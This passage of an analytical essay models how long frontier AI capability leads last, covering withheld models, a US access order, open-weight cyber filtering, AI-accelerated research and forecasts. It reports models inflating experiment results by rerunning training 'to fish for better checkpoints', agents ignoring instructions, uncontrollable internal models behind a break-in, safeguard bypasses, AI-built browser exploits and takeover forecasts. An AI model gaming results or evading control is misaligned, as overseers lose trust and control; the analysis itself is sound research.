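AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month cyber lag is also measured from the closed models' release dates (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). If each of those models had been in internal use for six weeks before release, the lag would be five and a half to eight and a half months.

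The correction may now be larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Without dates for the unreleased models, outsiders can't tell how many months to add to the public lag.

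### Denying followers a model to learn from

Keeping a model private also stops followers from distilling it. Suppose half of a follower's copying rate of 0.2 per month depends on querying the leader's model. If the leader releases the model immediately, the follower takes five months on average to reproduce the capability. If the leader waits six months, the follower copies at half the rate until then, and the average rises to 7.3 months. If the leader never releases the model, the average is ten months.

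To someone with only public dates, followers would seem to be catching up faster when they had actually slowed down. If the leader withholds the model for six months, the average time from its release until a follower matches it falls from 5 months to 2.7. This average counts the wait as zero in the 45% of cases where the follower matches the model before its release.

The 50% share is a guess. Kimi K3 is some evidence that outputs matter, because it was much weaker at cyberattacks than its general ability suggested, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. One plausible mechanism is that public models refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers sees few exploits to imitate. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the American models in the comparison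 ran with their system-level safeguards off, while the public versions have them on.

Later evidence suggests that followers can manage without those answers. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at exploit-building in under five months, although Anthropic had never released Mythos Preview to the public. Within about three months, Moonshot's next model scored far higher on the company's own exploit test. Denying access probably slows followers, but in cyber it hasn't delayed them for long.

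A leader who wants to preserve a lead by withholding a model would also have to keep the model's capabilities secret. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, rivals couldn't query the model, but they learned that such a model was possible.

Restricting a model to internal use does not remove the danger either. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Some of the people Mills spoke to want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Stopping would slow progress at the frontier, whereas withholding a finished model changes only who can use it.

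### When a government closes access

On 2 June 2026 a White House executive order set up a voluntary framework that lets the government examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen explain that Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic had no way to check nationality on that scale, so it shut off access to both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lawfare describes the order as the first case of the US enforcing export controls on access to an AI model.

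Some cyber-defence organisations and critical-infrastructure operators had regained access to Mythos 5 by 27 June, according to Huxiu's *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026). OpenAI was meanwhile limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the models returned on 1 July.

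If half the copying rate depends on access, a 19-day shutdown lengthens the average lead by about nine days. The gain may be smaller, because the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Keeping researchers away from their company's best models can slow the leader as well as the followers.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the framework for pre-release reviews had so far not covered open-source models. A review that delays only closed models shortens the public lead by up to a month. The rules may have changed since the report. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, explains that the government still hadn't published the framework in October, so even the list of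 covered models was unclear.

The June order could take effect because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, no government could have recalled the models.

### Three choices by open-weight developers

Moonshot noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro got steadily better at building exploits as its post-training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the data for an earlier training stage and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

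Moonshot then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the filtering. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

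So the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker might make up the difference by trying more often. If attempts were independent, five attempts with the filtered model would be more likely to succeed than three with the unfiltered one. Some flaws are harder than others, so the number of attempts needed is probably higher. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

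An attacker might not need to work around Moonshot's filter. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot, so using it instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would recover half of the score lost to the filter.

Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. It did not promise to make the model harmless. The company said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed that as a rule, closed models would keep a lead of at least three months over downloadable ones. This would change little at the current pace, since the average lead on Epoch's scores was 201 days and the shortest was 71. The rule would matter more if followers sped up. It would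 also matter if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, because a developer who kept to the rule would then have to stay behind the closed models already public.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, and it limited the most sensitive cyber functions of its own service to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that these guardrails were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require registration for their most capable hacking models. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people used the weights after publication.

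Two weeks is long enough to test a model and improve its safeguards, but not to repair much software. Even Project Glasswing's head start of almost five months was too short to fix everything.

Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model, Qwen4-Max, releasing it on 16 November only as a paid service and in its own apps. In August it had published the weights of the model's predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a Max model, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised open versions of smaller models in the Qwen4 series. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also removed training data meant to boost attack skills and kept data for finding and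 fixing flaws.

Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed for reasons other than safety, since it also has a flagship model to sell. It is unclear how much the decision kept from the public, because withholding a model makes a difference only if it is better than the models people can download. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, and anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

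Money and chips influence these choices at least as much as danger does. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity three days after unveiling Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. A chip shortage can therefore both lower a follower's copying rate and raise its release rate. Meta, which has more computing power than Moonshot, launched a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October and published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, three days later, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*.

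### Whether restriction helps defenders

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, argues that companies shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it set, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can still repair their models after release.

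The same refusals can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails on leading American models prevented the company from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated. Z.ai makes a similar case for small security teams, and Moonshot gives the example of old code that rarely gets a security review. Attackers have used open tools too. Axios cites researchers who found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

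Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse, but its weights didn't have to be public. Vetted access would have worked as well if the company had obtained it before the attack. It is much less certain that vetted-access programmes can enrol thousands of small organisations in advance.

Restricted access works best for widely used software. If Apple fixes a flaw that the model found, everyone who installs the update benefits. Restricted access works badly for a hospital's own ageing booking system, which no outside partner is likely to examine.

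The argument for restricting access also gets weaker with time. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, keeping small defenders from using the closed one deprives them of a tool and provides very little protection.

Commercial interests are involved throughout the dispute. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence attracted attention, and Anthropic didn't sign.

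### If developers refuse permanently

If a capability has only one possible follower, and there is a 30% chance that this follower will never release it, then the lead over publicly available models has a 30% chance of never ending. Its average length is therefore infinite, however quickly the follower copies. This is more extreme than a fat tail, because the chance that the lead outlasts any given time never drops below 30%. The lead in reproduction still ends when the follower copies the capability, whether or not the follower releases it.

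If five followers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.2%. The table assumes that there are ten followers, that each copies at a rate of 0.2 per month, and that those willing to publish their weights take half a month to do it.

| Followers willing to publish | Average time until anyone can download the capability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month |
| 5 | 1.5 months |
| 2 | 3 months |
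| 1 | 5.5 months |
| None | Never |

The first five refusals to release together add only two weeks to the lead, but the last one makes it permanent. A company that withholds its model out of caution therefore achieves little on its own, and the least cautious capable developer largely decides when the public gets access.

A government could change this by binding many developers at once. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to Baptista. If Beijing counted published weights as exports, one rule could stop several of the strongest open-weight developers from publishing theirs. The five followers' decisions would then no longer be independent, and the chance that all of them refuse could be close to 30% again.

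Even then, it would be hard to guarantee that a capability is never released. Alibaba reversed its policy on Max models within three months, and a reversal in the other direction could be just as quick. Thieves could publish a model that its developer had meant to keep. Falling costs also bring in new developers. On the earlier figures, a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could reproduce a capability without distillation about 27 months after it first appeared, and could then release it even if every larger developer had refused to.

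## When a lead speeds up the leader's own research

So far the ladder model has assumed that a leader climbs at the same speed whether its rivals are level with it or far behind. That may be wrong for AI, because a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. If being ahead makes the leader faster, its lead helps it pull further ahead, and the logarithm of the capability ratio has a fat tail as well as the ratio itself. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up research at the leading companies, but much less that it was helping them more than it helped their followers.

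### Growth that rises with the gap

Go back to one leader and one follower, who copies in full at a constant rate μ. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's, so that *x* is zero when they are level. With smooth growth, *x* used to rise at the steady rate g between copies. Suppose it now rises at

g(1 + β*x*),

where β measures how much a lead speeds up the leader. Once *x* reaches 1/β, the leader is moving twice as fast as it does when the two are level.

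Starting from zero, the log gap after a time *t* without a copy is

*x* = (e^(gβ*t*) − 1)/β.

Turning this round, the leader needs ln(1 + β*X*)/(gβ) to build up a log gap of *X*. The chance that the follower goes that long without copying is e^(−μ*t*), as before, so

P(*x* > *X*) = (1 + β*X*)^(−μ/(gβ)).

This formula gives the log gap the same Lomax curve that an uncertain copying rate gave lead durations. Far out in the tail, each doubling of the log gap, which squares the ratio, cuts the chance by about the same factor. As β approaches zero, the formula becomes the basic power law for the ratio. For any β above zero, the average ratio is infinite.

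In a made-up example, the follower still copies every five months on average, and the frontier still doubles every six months when the two are level. But the leader's growth rate is now twice as high when it has four times the follower's capability. Then β is 1/ln 4, or about 0.72, gβ is one-twelfth per month, and the exponent μ/(gβ) is 2.4. The chance that the leader is more than 64 times ahead rises from 0.07% at constant growth to 3.6%, and the chance that it is more than a million times ahead rises from about one in 24 billion to 0.3%.

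This speedup doesn't make leads last longer, because it doesn't change the copying rate. A year without a copy is as rare as before, but it now leaves the leader 11 times ahead instead of four.

### Growth that runs away

A slightly stronger feedback changes the result completely. If the log gap grows at g(1 + β*x*)², the same method gives

*x* = g*t*/(1 − gβ*t*).

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero when *t* is 1/(gβ), so the gap becomes unbounded after a finite time. The follower fails to copy before then with probability

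e^(−μ/(gβ)).

In the example, the gap becomes unbounded after twelve months, and the chance that no copy comes first is e^(−2.4), or about 9%.

| Months since the last copy | Chance that it is longer | Ratio at constant growth | Ratio if growth rises with 1 + β*x* | Ratio if growth rises with (1 + β*x*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 30% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 17% | 2.8 | 4.7 | 64 |
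| 12 | 9% | 4 | 11 | unbounded |
| 24 | 0.8% | 16 | 7,000 | unbounded |

The three columns are hard to tell apart for the first few months, so a researcher with noisy scores could watch a race for half a year without knowing which rule it was following.

The 9% chance of an escape applies to each lead separately. Each time the follower copies, the leader gets another try, so an escape would eventually happen, after about four years on average in this example. This average wait is extremely sensitive to β. If β were half as large, the follower would have 24 months to copy instead of 12, and the average wait would be about 50 years. Adding followers reduces the risk about as much if they copy independently. With three followers at the original rate, the chance per lead would then fall to 0.07%, but it would stay at 9% if they all learned from the same events.

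In practice, the gap would never become infinite, because large training runs take weeks or months, experiments need chips, and some questions have to wait for results from the physical world. These limits would slow the leader long before the twelfth month, though nobody knows at what ratio they would start to do so. The right-hand column is therefore most useful for its middle rows, which show that a follower who is nine months late might be much further behind than nine months of ordinary progress.

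### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 and planned a sequel with four new speakers for October 2026, according to a sponsor's notice in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Hanson held that innovations leak to rivals through copying, trade and hiring. In his account, growth comes from many small improvements scattered across the economy, and any one project depends on tools and ideas from elsewhere. He thought a single team could pull far ahead only with an innovation that was both unusually large and unusually hard to copy, and that there had been few of these in history. He used the arrival of farming and industry as his guide to what a new leap in growth would look like.

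Yudkowsky thought history was a poor guide here, because earlier inventions had left the inventors' brains as they were. An AI that improves its own design also improves its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in how many neutrons each fission sets off separates a reaction that dies out from one that grows. He also argued that a fairly small difference in brain design between humans and chimpanzees let humans build cities and aircraft, which chimpanzees have never copied.

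In terms of the model, Yudkowsky expected a large β, while Hanson expected μ to stay high and doubted that one project's β could be large. Both numbers appear in the exponent μ/(gβ), so the outcome depends on both. The record since 2008 supports Hanson's view of leakage. Open-weight models have taken months to match closed ones, and OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview in only about two weeks. But until recently, AI contributed too little to AI research for this record to test Yudkowsky's prediction of a large β.

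### A fixed stock of chips

The modern version of the dispute is about whether software alone could produce a runaway. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a loop in which better AIs use a fixed pool of computing power more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs, and this continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out.

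Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, analysed this loop in 2025 using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is two, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much effort as the last. But the previous doubling also let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the new one takes only 71% as long. If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones together would take another fourteen or fifteen months. When *r* is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last and the loop fades. Davidson and Houlden expected *r* to fall as software neared its limits. They still gave about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less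 than one.

The standard objection is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and more researchers would have to share the same chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of research by only 41%. In the example with *r* at two, that gain exactly offsets the extra effort each new doubling requires, so every doubling takes six months and there is no explosion.

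*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes both the feedback and the limit. A fictional American company eventually has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each working at about fifty times human speed. Together they make algorithmic progress only about fifty times faster, because they are short of chips. A Chinese rival steals the weights of one of the company's models early in 2027 and is still only about two months behind in the autumn, but at the faster pace, two months of algorithmic progress equals more than eight years at the old one.

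### How much AI was speeding up the leaders

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

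In the made-up example with the milder feedback rule, a leader that goes a year without a copy progresses on average 1.7 times as fast as its base rate, which is within METR's interval. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas β describes how fast a leader moves when it is ahead of a rival. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times. Anthropic's higher figure might suggest that it was pulling away from the others, but METR says the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

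Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are an attempt to keep μ low. They also mean that the best public evidence on whether a lead speeds up the leader's own research lacks the details that followers would most want.

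Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that for progress to double in speed, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.) Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Better algorithms, in turn, depend on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two count equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten, compared with the figure of about twelve that Anthropic's staff reported.

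The companies' own figures show how much work they have handed over:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported in June.
- Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In over 90% of the work it was at least a collaborator, and in none of it did Claude work entirely alone.
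- OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August.

It is easy to read too much into these figures, which measure activity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes OpenAI's agents as producing more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI counted effort, and an agent can spend a day on something useless. The 26% could be biased because Claude did the grading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how people did them, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the degree of automation. The rise since February is probably real, since a biased grader would have inflated both the earlier and later figures, but the level is much less certain.

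Google's experience seems to have been different. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it had already done so. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so this doesn't prove that Google's research was slower.

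### Experiments on AI as a researcher

Results from controlled tests are less dramatic. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their methods with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

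Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This makes research done by AI less useful to a leader, because people have to check all of it.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues tried a more open-ended test. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' account of the test, describes agents that dropped ambitious targets within a day and ignored instructions.

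These results and METR's can both be true. An agent that can't run a project may still save its user most of a week, and METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The tests also used only three research questions, and public models that were behind the companies' internal ones. Still, the results are evidence against the stronger feedback rule as a description of 2026. While people still choose the questions and check the answers, the hours they can work limit how fast the feedback loop can run.

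### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Forecasters looking at the same evidence disagree by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why. He argues that AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, and that AI research resembles those problems more than most of mathematics does. A company doesn't need a deep theory of why a new recipe works if it can see that the model has improved. Erdil thinks the evidence for a software-only runaway is too thin to justify much confidence.

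The table also includes Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil; the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026); and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark (May) | An AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Patel (November) | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
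| Patel (November) | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano (November) | AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo (November) | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil (November) | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil (November) | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

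The difference between Kokotajlo and Erdil matters little to someone planning for long leads, who would have to take the possibility seriously at either 20% or 50%. None of these forecasts includes how far the second developer to get there would be behind the first, which determines how long the first would be the only one with the result.

### Followers have AI researchers too

Suppose the speed of research depends on how capable a developer's own models are, and every developer follows the same path. A follower five months behind then stays five months behind, because it speeds up at each level just as the leader did. The gap in capability still widens as research speeds up. A five-month lead makes the leader 1.8 times as capable as the follower when capability doubles every six months, 3.2 times when it doubles every three months, and 10 times when it doubles every six weeks.

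The lag itself can grow only if being ahead gives the leader some advantage. One candidate is early access. The Rundown AI points out that a laboratory can use a new model in its own research before outsiders get it, and that the benefit could compound, though nobody has measured its size. Another candidate is money for chips. In an interview, SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026.

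So far, measured lags do not show the leader pulling away. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was still about three months behind the best released closed model, after a year in which Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes Anthropic's internal models. If so, the lead could be widening without showing up in public lags, which leave out internal models.

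AI might also raise the copying rate. Suppose it multiplies the follower's μ by the same 1 + β*x* that multiplies the leader's growth. Each extra bit of log gap then takes the leader less time, but the follower's chance of copying during that time is the same as it always was. The chance of a log gap above *X* goes back to

e^(−μ*X*/g),

which is the basic power law for the ratio again. In the example, the chance of a 64-fold lead falls from 3.6% back to 0.07%. The stronger rule loses its runaway in the same way if copying speeds up by the square as well. So the new fat tail depends on AI helping the leader to invent more than it helps followers to copy.

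Copying may keep up with the leader's faster research. A follower knows that the capability is possible and can often test whether it has succeeded, and AI is best suited to well-defined goals like this. While leaders sell access to their best models, followers can pay to use them for research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models, so followers can also benefit from the improvement it found. They would benefit less if leaders kept their best models in-house.

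Epoch AI's experiment gives some evidence the other way. Two newer models had probably seen the paper describing the human invention, which made the task closer to copying. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, but it didn't match the paper's score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. A follower trying to reproduce Anthropic's secret methods would have less to work from, because no paper describes them.

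Chips limit followers as well. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with university partners, is building open tests of AI research agents so that more people can take part in this kind of work. A single run of each of its three sample tasks takes between about 6,000 and 21,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That is a serious expense for a university, though a small one for a leading company.

Theft would matter more in this race than in an ordinary one. A thief who steals weights normally falls behind again when the leader improves, but a stolen model that can do AI research can help build its own successor. Christiano worries that China could steal such a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, leaving American companies unable to slow down even if their models were going wrong. He wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets.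 A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

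## A forecast from the corrected model

Suppose a company announces that its new model has a dangerous ability no other model has shown, as Anthropic did with exploit-building in April 2026. The corrected ladder model predicts an average lead of about five months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. It predicts that half of such leads end within a little over three and a half months and one in ten within about ten weeks, but one in twenty lasts more than a year.

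### Fitting the forecast to the measured leads

The forecast is the sum of three periods: a fixed delay *d* while the follower works out and trains its own version, a random wait for success, and a fixed wait *r* before the follower publishes the weights.

The forecast assumes an average lead of five months, a judgement call that gives more weight to recent cases. The 15 leads on Epoch AI's scores averaged 201 days, or 6.6 months, but they go back to GPT-4 in 2023. Two recent leads were shorter. Anthropic's lead over open-weight models in exploit-building lasted about 143 days. On the Progress Index, Raschka's dates imply that Claude Fable 5 stayed ahead of the open-weight models in the comparison for 148 days, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months in hacking, judging models by how long their tasks would take a person.

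The spread of the 15 leads puts the average random wait at about 100 days, or 62 without GPT-4, so three months is a reasonable round figure. That leaves two months for the fixed periods. The shortest of the 15 leads lasted 71 days, so a two-month minimum is consistent with all of them.

Publishing the weights takes about half a month of those two months. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai took 14 days to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 and missed its own announced date. Moonshot took 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. So *r* is 0.5 months and *d* is the remaining 1.5.

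The last step is to make the copying rate uncertain, using the gamma distribution from before:

P(lead > *T*) = (θ/(θ + *T* − *d* − *r*))^*k*, for *T* longer than *d* + *r*.

The number *k* is roughly how many comparable past cases the forecast rests on. (Someone with no idea of even the order of magnitude of μ, who then saw *k* waits end after θ months of waiting in total, would arrive at exactly this formula.) Seven open releases ended the 15 measured leads, so *k* would be about seven if the next dangerous capability were just like the old ones. It may not be, so *k* = 3 is a more cautious guess. An average wait of three months then requires θ = 6, and the formula becomes

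P(lead > *T*) = (6/(4 + *T*))³.

The chance that a lead lasts more than a year is (6/16)³, or about 5%. With these settings, the leads have a standard deviation of 5.2 months, compared with 3.3 in the data. The forecast is deliberately wider because we can't learn much about rare cases from seven releases.

### Four forecasts with the same average

All four versions in the table have an average lead of five months.

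| Version | Longer than 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wait only | 55% | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 2-month delay, then a 3-month average wait | 72% | 26% | 4% | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| The same, with a slightly uncertain rate (*k* = 7) | 68% | 25% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| The same, with a very uncertain rate (*k* = 3) | 63% | 22% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |

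The delay makes a three-month lead more likely and a one-year lead less than half as likely. Uncertainty about the rate matters mainly for leads of more than two years. It raises the chance of a lead that long about 15-fold, from 0.07% to 1%, and the chance of a three-year lead nearly 300-fold.

GPT-4's 497-day lead is slight evidence for an uncertain rate over a known one. If the 15 leads were independent, the chance of at least one lasting that long would be about 32% with an uncertain rate (*k* = 3) and 12% with a known rate, so the lead doesn't rule out either assumption.

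### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one part of the forecast at a time, except that its second-last row refits both the delay and the wait.

| Change to the forecast | Longer than 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 5% | 1% |
| Delay and release take 1 month | 42% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Delay and release take 3 months | near 100% | 6% | 1.1% |
| Random wait averages 1.5 months | 42% | 1% | 0.2% |
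| Random wait averages 6 months | 79% | 16% | 4% |
| Delay and wait of 3.3 months each, as in all 15 leads | near 100% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 10% chance that nobody ever publishes | 67% | 15% | 11% |

For a three-month lead, the fixed delay matters most, and researchers have at least some data on it. For a two-year lead, the chance that every capable developer refuses to publish matters far more than anything else. The 10% used for that chance is purely illustrative, since no one has data on permanent refusals. The value of *k* and the half-month release wait are also illustrative, because *k* is a guess and the wait comes from a few Chinese releases in one year.

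All of these odds are for leads measured from the leader's announcement, so any private use before then makes the actual lead longer. That private period may be growing. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

### How quickly defenders have to move

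A lead gives defenders time to fix flaws, but a fix protects people only once it reaches their computers. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before it ships them to users. During this "patch gap", an attacker can study the code to learn what is wrong with the version people are still running.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The researchers tested all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In every case, the model produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without a click or download. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

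The low price excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same amount on Google Chrome without a successful attack, though they don't consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or newer models. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it, so later attacks should be harder.

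Neither Z.ai nor any other company serving the model stopped the experiment. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Defenders can't count on much protection against this sort of attack after the weights are released.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues warn that this "might not be fast enough" against an attack that takes under two days. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship and moving fixes from test versions to users sooner. A browser maker could plausibly change its release process within even a two-month lead. Project Glasswing's partners found that repairing the software itself takes longer.

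Lambert rightly points out that a working Firefox exploit doesn't harm ordinary users by itself, because an attacker still has to get them to visit the malicious page. But criminals already know how to lure people to web pages, so this step probably delays attacks less than building the exploit used to.

### A wait before AI helps build its successor

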